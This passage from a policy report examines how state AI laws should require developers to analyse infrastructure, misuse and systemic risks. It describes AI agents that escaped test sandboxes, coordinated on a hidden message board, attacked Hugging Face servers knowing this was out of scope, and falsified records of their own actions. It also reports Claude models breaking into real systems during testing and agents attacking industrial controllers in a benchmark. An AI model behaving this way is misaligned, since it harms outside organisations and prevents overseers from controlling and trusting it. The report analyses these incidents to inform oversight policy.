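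In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could acquire that knowledge during an attack. They connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulated processes, such as heating a tank or keeping its contents at the right level. Each agent received a network connection to a controller, a general description of the process and a harmful goal. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and what to change. In 75 of 240 attempts (31.3 per cent), the agent caused the harmful condition and maintained it for the required 30 seconds.

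That average combines very different results. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other four together succeeded in 37 of 192. OpenAI has since released several more capable models. A developer that cites an average across models could therefore greatly understate what its newest model can do.

In 98 of the failed attempts, the agent never obtained valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed something that affected the process but couldn't sustain the harmful condition. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment and gave the agents more detailed readings from the process, the share that succeeded after making a relevant change rose from 44.2 to 64.0 per cent. A developer shouldn't count unfamiliar equipment as a safeguard, because Zhou and colleagues conclude that it slows agents down but isn't a lasting barrier.

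The 31.3 per cent figure is not the chance that an attack on a real plant would succeed. The agents began with a connection to the controller, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. The study didn't measure damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant, and no operators were there to notice a problem and intervene.

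The UK's AISI has tested an earlier part of such an attack. In its Cooling Tower range, a model starts inside a company's network and tries to reach and disrupt the industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack. An older version of Claude Mythos Preview failed the range, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI, though the network had no active defenders.

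If a developer reports that a model failed an infrastructure test, it should say at which step the model failed. It should also run some attempts that begin at the control system itself, because an attacker with a stolen password could skip the steps that stopped the model.

### The attack on Monterrey's water utility

The best-documented real case is probably an attack on a water utility. Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, cited it to show that the law addresses real dangers. The Capitol News Illinois article republished by WTOP doesn't name the utility, but Didech's description matches an intrusion at the one that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. That utility has roughly five million customers, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

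The fullest account is *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, which examined more than 350 files that Gambit Security had recovered from a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. In January 2026, an unknown attacker who had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems broke into the utility's office network and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, identified it as important and recommended it as a target. It then researched the product, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems.

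Someone did use AI to attack a water utility, as Didech said, but the case shows only that a model helped the attacker find the equipment and try to reach it. Dragos concludes that current models don't give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems, though they make those systems easier for intruders to notice. It also found that Claude cut the work on attack tools from days or weeks to hours.

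A developer couldn't show that its model adds little risk just by citing that conclusion, because help can be dangerous without being new. This attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied that knowledge. Marginal risk depends on how many people could already have done the same without the model. The conclusion also describes what investigators had seen attackers do by early 2026, whereas the controller tests show what models can do in a laboratory. Real attackers may not have caught up with those results yet.

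A password stopped this attack, and many utilities have weaker ones. A convincing filing would test the model against both well and poorly protected systems, include trials with defenders who can respond, and compare how people without industrial experience perform with and without the model. The state laws wouldn't clearly require any of this. Even if the Monterrey attack had succeeded and caused enough harm to qualify, a developer could argue that it fell outside the definition of catastrophic risk because a person was directing Claude.

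### When an operator's own agent makes a mistake

Few operators currently seem to let a frontier model control equipment directly. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and six foreign agencies, operators usually use simpler predictive models close to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault. They usually use language models in the business part of the organisation, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

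This limits the immediate danger from agent errors but doesn't remove it, because staff may act on a model's bad advice. CISA and its partners describe several risks. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes. False alarms can distract operators or cause an unnecessary shutdown. If nobody can tell why a model made a decision, recovery takes longer. Operators who rely on the model too much may overlook problems it misses, and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

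Over-reliance matters because most safety arguments for agents assume that a person will catch their mistakes. Suppose an agent at a water plant takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a dangerous mistake, which works out to one every ten days. If staff catch 95 per cent of these mistakes, one gets through about every 200 days. If they come to trust the agent and catch only 80 per cent, one gets through about every 50 days, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

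The developer can estimate the agent's error rate on simulated plants, but only the operator can measure how many errors its staff catch. The developer's tests should include faulty sensors, lost connections and conflicting instructions, because an agent that performs well on an ordinary day may not stop when it should. They should also include malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads, since an outsider could use these to cause what looks like an ordinary mistake. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to go ahead, the kind of mistake that could open the wrong valve at a water plant.

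Scoring also matters, because a test that rewards an agent only for finishing its task can give full marks to an agent that causes an outage. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small pilot at Stanford University, tested four models on finding security problems in a simulated water-treatment control system and a web application. It assessed both what they found and whether they kept the systems available. Two scenarios are too few to estimate how often an agent would cause an outage, but a developer could use the same method on a larger scale.

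### Many operators, one model

Researchers have not yet documented an AI model causing the kind of widespread infrastructure failure a state would most want to prevent. The closest measured example came from ordinary software, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world on July 19, 2024. It disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines and roughly 75 per cent of the leading healthcare organisations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

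The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, an insurer that also monitors cloud services, put the average loss at $44 million per affected company. The same fault cost airlines an average of $143 million, about 24 times the $6 million average for manufacturers. Healthcare had the largest total loss of any sector, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

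These figures are unaudited estimates that Parametrix produced within five days. They leave out Microsoft and everyone outside the Fortune 500, including smaller companies and public services, so the total was probably much higher. Insurance claims wouldn't show the full loss either, because Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it, and Gorelick (2024) reports that two other firms also expected most of it to be uninsured. A dollar figure also can't show how many patients waited longer for treatment. Because the estimate consists of lost revenue and extra expenses, even a loss of this size might not count towards the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

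#### A worked example

Suppose fifty water utilities use AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of an outage that the AI causes. The expected number of outages is 0.5 a year, whether the utilities' risks are independent or all come from a single fault in a shared model. But the shared fault would create a 1 per cent chance each year that all fifty utilities fail at once, which is extremely unlikely if the risks are independent.

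| | Fifty independent causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outages per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one outage in a year | About 39 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | Less than one in ten billion | 1 per cent |
| Chance of no outages in ten years | Less than 1 per cent | About 90 per cent |

If the causes are independent, a utility that fails can probably borrow staff and equipment from its neighbours, but if all fifty fail together, none has any to spare. If each outage costs $30 million, the expected loss is $15 million a year in both cases, but the shared fault costs $1.5 billion on a single day.

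The last row of the table matters most for a reviewer because a developer can't use a good safety record to rule out a shared failure. Ten years without an outage would be strong evidence against fifty independent 1 per cent risks, but it is what one would expect if there were a risk of a shared failure that hadn't happened yet.

Real utilities would fall between these extremes because their equipment and backups differ. But even if a shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each utility's risk, the chance of ten or more failing in a year is about one in 1,000, more than ten million times higher than if the causes were independent. A filing that gives only an average risk per customer therefore leaves out how many customers could fail at once, which is the most important number.

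#### What can reduce a shared failure?

The CrowdStrike outage offers some evidence that using different suppliers helps. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that software and IT services companies, excluding Microsoft, suffered less, and suggested that insurers spread their risk across industries that rely on different providers. Counting AI products is a poor way to measure supplier diversity, because several products may use the same underlying model or run in the same data centre.

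A developer can also release updates in stages. If five of the fifty utilities receive an update a week before the others, a fault that appears within days affects five instead of fifty. Staging does little against a fault that takes months to appear, or against a security flaw already present in every copy.

Switching off a model quickly is a safeguard in the cybersecurity and biosecurity analyses because it stops further misuse, but it would cause an outage at a utility that can't work without the model. The infrastructure analysis should therefore state what would happen to essential services if the developer, a court or a government suddenly cut off access. A good plan might keep an older, less capable model available to such customers and require them to practise working without either model. If the developer couldn't switch off a dangerous model without cutting off hospitals, that would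 be a serious problem, and the other two analyses wouldn't reveal it.

### Who has the information?

A developer working alone can do most of the capability testing for the attack route, about half the work for agent errors, and much less for shared failures.

| Route | What the developer can assess alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | What the model can do to simulated control systems; how well safeguards block it | From utilities and their regulators: which real systems are exposed, and what manual or mechanical protection they have |
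| Agent error | Error rates on simulated plants; whether the agent stops when it is unsure | From utilities and equipment suppliers: what the agent can control, how the plant responds, and how many errors staff catch |
| Shared failure | Its own outage record, its way of releasing updates, and its direct customers | From cloud providers and software suppliers: who depends on the model indirectly. From utilities: how long they can manage without it |

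Suppose a developer estimates a 2 per cent chance per year that its service will be down for more than a day. Fifty water utilities use the service, and ten of them, which together serve 300,000 people, can't run by hand for a week. The chance that 300,000 people lose their water supply because of the AI service is then 2 per cent a year. The developer knows only the chance of an outage. Each utility knows how long it can run by hand, and a state regulator may be the only body that can combine the figures.

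The information will be hard to get. Private companies own much of the country's infrastructure, and reporting a weakness can damage their reputation or expose them to legal trouble. The Congressional Research Service found that some states declined to contribute to the federal list of critical assets, and several said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

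In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements under which companies and government had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence. It also directed federal bodies to pass most of the work of managing those risks to the states. A replacement for the confidential arrangements was still under consideration in early 2026. A state that wanted useful infrastructure analyses would probably have to build its own confidential channel. It would need to protect that channel well, because an attacker could choose targets from a list of the utilities that can't cope without a particular model.

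In the meantime, a developer can state its assumptions so that others can check them. For example, it might assume that no more than ten utilities in the state use the model for work that staff couldn't take over within four hours. The state could test that with a survey. If the number turned out to be thirty, everyone would know which part of the analysis to change.

### Can a developer foresee how people will use its model?

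Developers can reasonably object that the operator should do this analysis. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and its developer may never learn that an engineering firm has built it into a product sold to a small water company. A developer that has posted the weights for download may have no contact with users at all. The operator chose to use the model, knows the plant, and can install a manual override. The principles from CISA and its partners give operators most of the practical work, including assessing whether they need AI, testing it and building in ways to fail safely.

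As the objection says, a developer can't foresee particular uses, but it can foresee that some customers will connect an agent to industrial equipment, especially if it advertises the agent's ability to operate software without supervision. The developer also knows things about the model that no water company could find out by itself, such as how often the agent ignores a limit in its instructions or how its behaviour changed after the last update. An operator needs this information to design a sensible override.

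So the developer can do two things without knowing every customer. It can disclose known failures in enough detail for an operator to act on them. "The model may make mistakes" is useless to an engineer. It is much more useful to know that the agent continued after losing a sensor reading in 12 of 200 simulated trials. The developer can also set conditions of use for essential services:

- a person must approve any action that staff couldn't quickly reverse;
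- a separate safety system, which the agent can't change, must be able to stop the equipment;
- the operator must regularly practise running the service without the model;
- a supplier that builds the model into an infrastructure product must tell the developer.

These conditions are useful only to the extent that the developer can enforce them. A company could write "not for use in critical infrastructure" in its terms, ignore the utilities that use its model anyway, and claim that it had no infrastructure risk to analyse. A state should give such a ban little weight unless the developer looks for violations and can report how many it has found. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer can't enforce any conditions, so it should assume that some operators will break them.

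Any analysis of downstream use will still contain some wrong guesses, so developers need a way to correct them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, then report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakens one of the case's claims. Under a similar rule for infrastructure, a developer whose analysis assumed that no utility let the model control chlorine levels would have to tell the state as soon as it found one that did, even if the water was safe.

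## When is an analysis due, and when must it be redone?

Under state law, the deadline for a developer's public report depends on when the model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test that did not involve a release. A state that wants an analysis before harm occurs therefore has to set an earlier deadline for at least part of it. It also has to decide which later changes to a model require a new analysis.

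### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could attack computer systems. One was an internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, that the company never intended to release. The other was the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment.

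Agents had been bypassing the sandbox since May, when some received training tasks that required files from the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report, they began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. By May 26 some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. In late June, agents under test gained administrator control of the service. An alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Artifactory failed under the load on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on July 7.

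The next day, agents set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to trick the software that scored the test. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found working login details for the platform on the open internet, and on July 11 another got a Hugging Face server to run its commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they knew it was outside the test's scope and unethical.

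By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted a faster response.

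The outside investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated.

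The breach led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that ran the test environment, had left it connected. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another was a research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

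A filing due at release would have come too late for these incidents, or not at all for the two models that weren't meant for release. For the commercial models, it would have described a version with safeguards on. Both companies say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour, so an accurate release analysis could still have been irrelevant to the breaches.

OpenAI might not have owed California an incident report. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct arguably fits the fourth, but they falsified records to fool the scoring software, not OpenAI's staff. The EU's rules are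 stricter, with a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP.

### Four possible dates

| Filing due | What the developer could describe | Which harm it could address | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier models' abilities; how it will contain the new one | Agents escaping during training | Anything specific to the new model, which doesn't exist yet |
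| Before internal use | Early test results; which staff and systems the model can reach | Damage inside the company, or from inside it | Harm during the tests that produced those results |
| Before outside testing | Fuller results; the outside tester's network and monitoring | Mistakes between developer and tester | Harm during the company's own tests |
| Before release | Full results, with tested safeguards | Misuse by customers | Everything that happened earlier |

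A single due date won't work, because a developer can't report a model's abilities before testing it, and the tests can themselves cause harm. A state could instead require the analysis in stages. Before training begins, the developer would file a short containment plan that assumes the new model will be more capable than the last. The plan would explain how the company isolates agents, who watches them and who can stop a run. The developer would add early results before wide internal use, and details of the outside tester's set-up before outside testing. The full analysis would follow before release. California's periodic summaries of risk from internal use include some of this information, but their schedule doesn't depend on when a company starts a dangerous test.

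A containment plan might have done little good by itself. Before the breach OpenAI believed its sandbox was secure, and it would probably have written that in a plan filed in April. A duty to stop and refile when one of the plan's assumptions failed would have been more useful. One such assumption, that agents under test could not reach the internet, was false by May 26, and staff had further evidence of trouble on June 27 and July 5, all before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to recognise what the evidence meant, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board.

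### What counts as an update?

A changed model needs a new transparency report if it has been "substantially modified", but none of the three state laws defines that phrase. The laws leave large developers to set the criteria in their own frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes for New York. The original RAISE Act doesn't provide a definition either because, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, it didn't require a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't need a framework, so they have no written criteria.

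Even a large developer's framework may not settle when a new report is required. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, but the May 2026 version never uses the words "substantially modified". It allows OpenAI to run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, without saying how large a change would require a new California report. There are already disputes about what companies have promised in such documents. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

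OpenAI's framework is much clearer about updates to its EU model report. The company will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Further training, a new use of the model or a serious incident could do this. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It makes exceptions if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

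The EU approach is better suited to a risk analysis because it requires the analysis to be redone when the developer's reasoning no longer holds. A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, and the state laws leave it unclear whether the developer must then redo the analysis.

| Change | How it can raise risk | Is it a "substantially modified" model? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Adds skills or weakens refusals | Yes, if the effect is large |
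| New tools or internet access | Lets the model carry out what it could previously only describe | Unclear |
| A different harness | Gets better work from the same model | Unclear |
| Weaker safeguards | Exposes abilities the model already had | Unclear, especially if the safeguard is a separate filter |
| Wider access | Lets more people, and less carefully vetted ones, try to misuse it | Probably not |
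| Release of the weights | Ends monitoring, allows retraining, and can't be undone | Probably not, since the weights are the same |

A developer could argue that none of the last five changes modifies the model. A state could reply that SB 53 defines an AI model as a "system", which might include attached tools. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had clearer wording. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its term "post-training modification" covered fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A law using that term would still need to mention wider access and release of the weights separately.

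#### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A model might complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with a simple harness and 90 per cent with one that manages its notes better during long tasks.

A developer that tested the model only with the simple harness would badly underestimate its abilities. Giving customers the better harness later could increase their capabilities as much as a new model would, without any retraining. Outsiders also build harnesses, as the ARTEX attacks show, so a developer may not know when its analysis has gone out of date. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

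#### One model, two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each with different safeguards. It had done the same with Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for vetted users.

A state that required one analysis per product would receive two with the same capability results, while a state that required one per set of weights might receive an analysis that described only the safer product. The sensible filing has one account of what the model can do and a separate account of safeguards and residual risk for each version. It should also cover any version without the usual filters that the company uses for testing, since the July disclosures involved that kind. If Anthropic later gave ten times as many people access to Mythos 5.1, neither product would have changed, but the argument that vetting keeps the risk low would need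 to be reassessed.

### A tiered rule

Anthropic has proposed that developers update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. A state could use three tiers, because requiring a full analysis for every change would overwhelm a small agency with paperwork, and a single high threshold would miss many of the changes above. The numbers here are illustrative, and a state would need technical advice to set them.

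| Filing | Trigger | Contents | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any change to the model, tools, harness, safeguards or access that meets no trigger below | What changed, and the test results that place it in this tier | Within three working days after the change |
| Analysis of differences | A rise of 5 percentage points on a dangerous task since the last analysis; new tools or internet access; a weaker safeguard; ten times as many users of a less restricted version; failure of a stated assumption | The affected threat models, new evidence and revised residual risk | Before the change, or before suspended work resumes |
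| Full analysis | A new model; a rise of 20 points since the last full analysis; a dangerous capability threshold that tests can't rule out; release of weights | Every part of the analysis | Before the change |

Filing a notice would not reset the running total of a model's gains. Suppose a developer makes five updates, each raising the model's success rate on a hacking test by 4 points. Under the tiered rule, the second update brings the total gain to 8 points, which requires an analysis of differences. The fourth update requires another, and the fifth, which brings the total to 20 points, requires a full analysis. If the state compared each update only with the one before, the developer would file five notices and no analyses.

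The rule covers most of the cases in this section. A harness that raised a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 60 to 90 per cent would require a full analysis. A large expansion of access to Mythos 5.1 and the restart of OpenAI's tests on July 7 would each require an analysis of differences.

The 5-point trigger works less well when a model already scores 98 per cent, because the score can't rise by another 5 points. The developer would have to use a harder test or treat every significant change as if it had met the trigger. The rule also misses improvements by outsiders, since the developer hasn't changed anything. Testing the model every six months with the best publicly available harness would catch some of these. The developer runs the tests itself, so it could keep a change in the lowest tier by testing carelessly. The notice should therefore include enough detail for someone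 else to repeat the test.

### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that its makers keep improving. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, a company that follows it can make those changes without a new application.

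An AI developer could use such a plan for monthly updates to a filter that blocks hacking requests. The plan might require the new filter to catch at least as many harmful requests as the old one in a test that the filter's designers hadn't seen. An update that passed would need only a notice, even if the new filter let through a few requests that the old one had caught. An update that failed would need an analysis of differences.

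A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined purpose, and its maker can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Changes to a general-purpose model are harder to assess in advance, because further training can produce abilities that nobody planned and criminals will look for weaknesses in each new version. Advance plans therefore suit routine maintenance and changes to safeguards better than new tools, major training or the release of weights. The FDA can refuse to authorise a plan, but no state agency has that power over AI models. A state that copied the FDA's system without creating that power would let companies approve their own exceptions.

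### Would more filings delay security fixes?

Developers could fairly object that they shouldn't have to write a report before repairing a flaw they have just discovered. When OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over Artifactory, it shut down the affected service the same day. Any rule that delayed the shutdown would have been harmful.

States should let emergency fixes go ahead and require a notice afterwards. The exemption should cover any change that only adds a restriction, repairs a flaw or shuts something down. It should not cover other changes in the same update, or a developer could call a more capable model a security release. It also should not cover loosening a filter because customers complain about false alarms.

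Restarting a suspended activity is a separate decision from fixing it. OpenAI's repairs in early July were quick and blocked the routes it had found, but agents reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming. If an analysis of differences had been required before the restart, OpenAI would have had to explain why agents couldn't find another way out. OpenAI might not have predicted the new flaw, which nobody outside the tests knew about. But the analysis would have given someone a reason to ask why the agents kept trying to escape, and whether the test could run without a connection to Artifactory. This would have delayed test results by a few more days, plus whatever time the state took to review the filing.

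## How can misuse and systemic harm be forecast?

A test score shows what an AI model can do under test conditions. To judge whether releasing the model is acceptable, a state also needs to know roughly how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. Forecasters usually combine the three in one formula:

**Expected yearly harm = number of actors who try × chance of success × average harm per success**

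Expected harm is a long-run average, so the harm in a given year may be zero or many times the average. The marginal risk is expected harm with the model minus expected harm without it. If actors try more than once a year, the first term becomes the number of attempts.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups each try once a year to break into a large company. Successful attacks cause $50 million in damage on average, and one in fifty causes more than $1 billion. An attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success without the model, 3 per cent with the model without safeguards, and 1.5 per cent with the safeguards on.

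| | Without the model | With the model, unguarded | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| Marginal harm per year | – | $200 million | $50 million |
| Expected attacks per year above $1 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the harm that the model would otherwise add. The last row is closest to the state laws' $1 billion threshold for a single incident. With safeguards, such an attack would happen about once every 17 years, compared with once every 25 years without the model.

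Now suppose the developer makes the model free, and the number of groups that try rises from 200 to 2,000. The test results stay the same, but even with the safeguards on, the expected harm rises from $150 million to $1.5 billion a year, and the expected number of attacks above $1 billion rises to 0.6 a year. This tenfold increase is larger than the threefold difference between a harmless model and an unguarded one in the original example. Because capability tests don't measure how many people will try, a developer could take months to measure the chance of success precisely and still get the total badly wrong.

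The newcomers might be less skilled, and if that lowered the average success rate to 0.15 per cent, the expected harm would be the same as before. The harm the model adds also depends on why the number of groups grew. It is $1.4 billion a year if the model attracted the newcomers, but $500 million if all 2,000 groups would have attacked anyway, because the baseline is then $1 billion. A filing should therefore give the assumed number of actors with and without the model.

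### From a test score to a chance of success

Researchers have so far converted test scores into chances of success mainly by asking experts. The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

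The researchers told the experts to assume a 25 per cent chance without AI. The experts raised this to 30–35 per cent for the models of the time, and to 40–65 per cent for a model that had mastered the Cybench benchmark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, so the second case is no longer hypothetical.

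Only seven experts answered every question in the pilot, and they disagreed widely. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. The 25 per cent baseline was itself a forecast. Malware is only one step in an attack, so the estimate can't go straight into the formula.

#### Scenario trees

A *scenario tree* breaks an attack or accident into steps and gives each one a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that nuclear engineers use two kinds. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts from an initial failure and works forward to the possible outcomes.

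The 1 and 3 per cent in the worked example could come from a tree with four steps, all of which the attacker has to complete:

| Step | Without the model | With the model, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Install working malware | 25% | 50% |
| Reach valuable systems | 40% | 50% |
| Cause serious damage | 20% | 20% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **3%** |

The model doubles an attacker's chance of success at the malware step, but 97 per cent of attacks still fail, partly because the model doesn't help with the last step. If a later model raised the chance of success at the last step from 20 to 60 per cent, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 3 to 9 per cent. A developer should therefore concentrate its tests on the steps that stop most attackers.

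An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If a fraudulent email works 30 per cent of the time and an unrepaired software flaw also works 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in about 51 per cent of the time, provided the two are independent. A tree that includes only one of these routes underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

Each probability also has to assume that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each works 90 per cent of the time against the half of companies with poor defences and 10 per cent of the time against the half with good defences. Each step then works 50 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 per cent. The correct probability that all three work is 36.5 per cent, because an attacker who completes the first step is probably inside a poorly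 defended company and will find the next two easy.

#### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* deals with this by linking each uncertain quantity to the things that directly affect it. In the last example, the quality of a company's defences would be linked to all three steps. Analysts can then use new evidence, such as a test result, to update every estimate that depends on it.

Misuse and systemic harm are hard to forecast because a forecast can require so many estimates. An outcome with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 possible combinations of causes, and each may need its own probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models rely on the assumption that their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. A reviewer should ask which inputs a developer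 has treated as independent and why.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

*Structured elicitation* collects experts' estimates in a way designed to limit overconfidence and the influence of the most forceful speakers. In the version most of this work uses, each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately estimate again. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

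*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to produce a much fuller set of forecasts than the pilot. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of completing each step, and the damage per successful attack, first without AI and then with AI models that reach different benchmark scores.

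This takes a lot of experts' time. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates in each round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected yearly losses. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. This supports the worked example's point that a test of success rates would miss any growth in the number of attackers or in the damage per attack. The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, so they correspond to the unguarded column in the table.

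The simulated experts are the weakest part of the study. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare them with human experts, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher. AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, but this may partly reflect how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. A state should be wary of a filing that relies on simulated experts, particularly if the developer's own model simulated them.

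Human experts make mistakes too. One gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Developers should file the individual estimates and the reasons for them, because an average would hide such errors.

### Simulation and incident data

Once experts have given ranges for the inputs, a developer can combine them by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results.

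Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecasters are 90 per cent sure of each of these ranges:

- between 50 and 800 groups try each year, with a middle value of 200;
- between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent succeed, with a middle value of 1.5 per cent;
- the average success causes between $10 million and $250 million in damage, with a middle value of $50 million.

Multiplying the middle values gives $150 million, as before. If the inputs are independent and their high values are more spread out than their low ones (a lognormal distribution), the 90 per cent range for the total is about $14 million to $1.6 billion. The average is about $430 million, nearly three times the result from the middle values, because a few very bad combinations raise it. A developer that files only middle values will therefore tend to understate expected harm, even if each value is reasonable.

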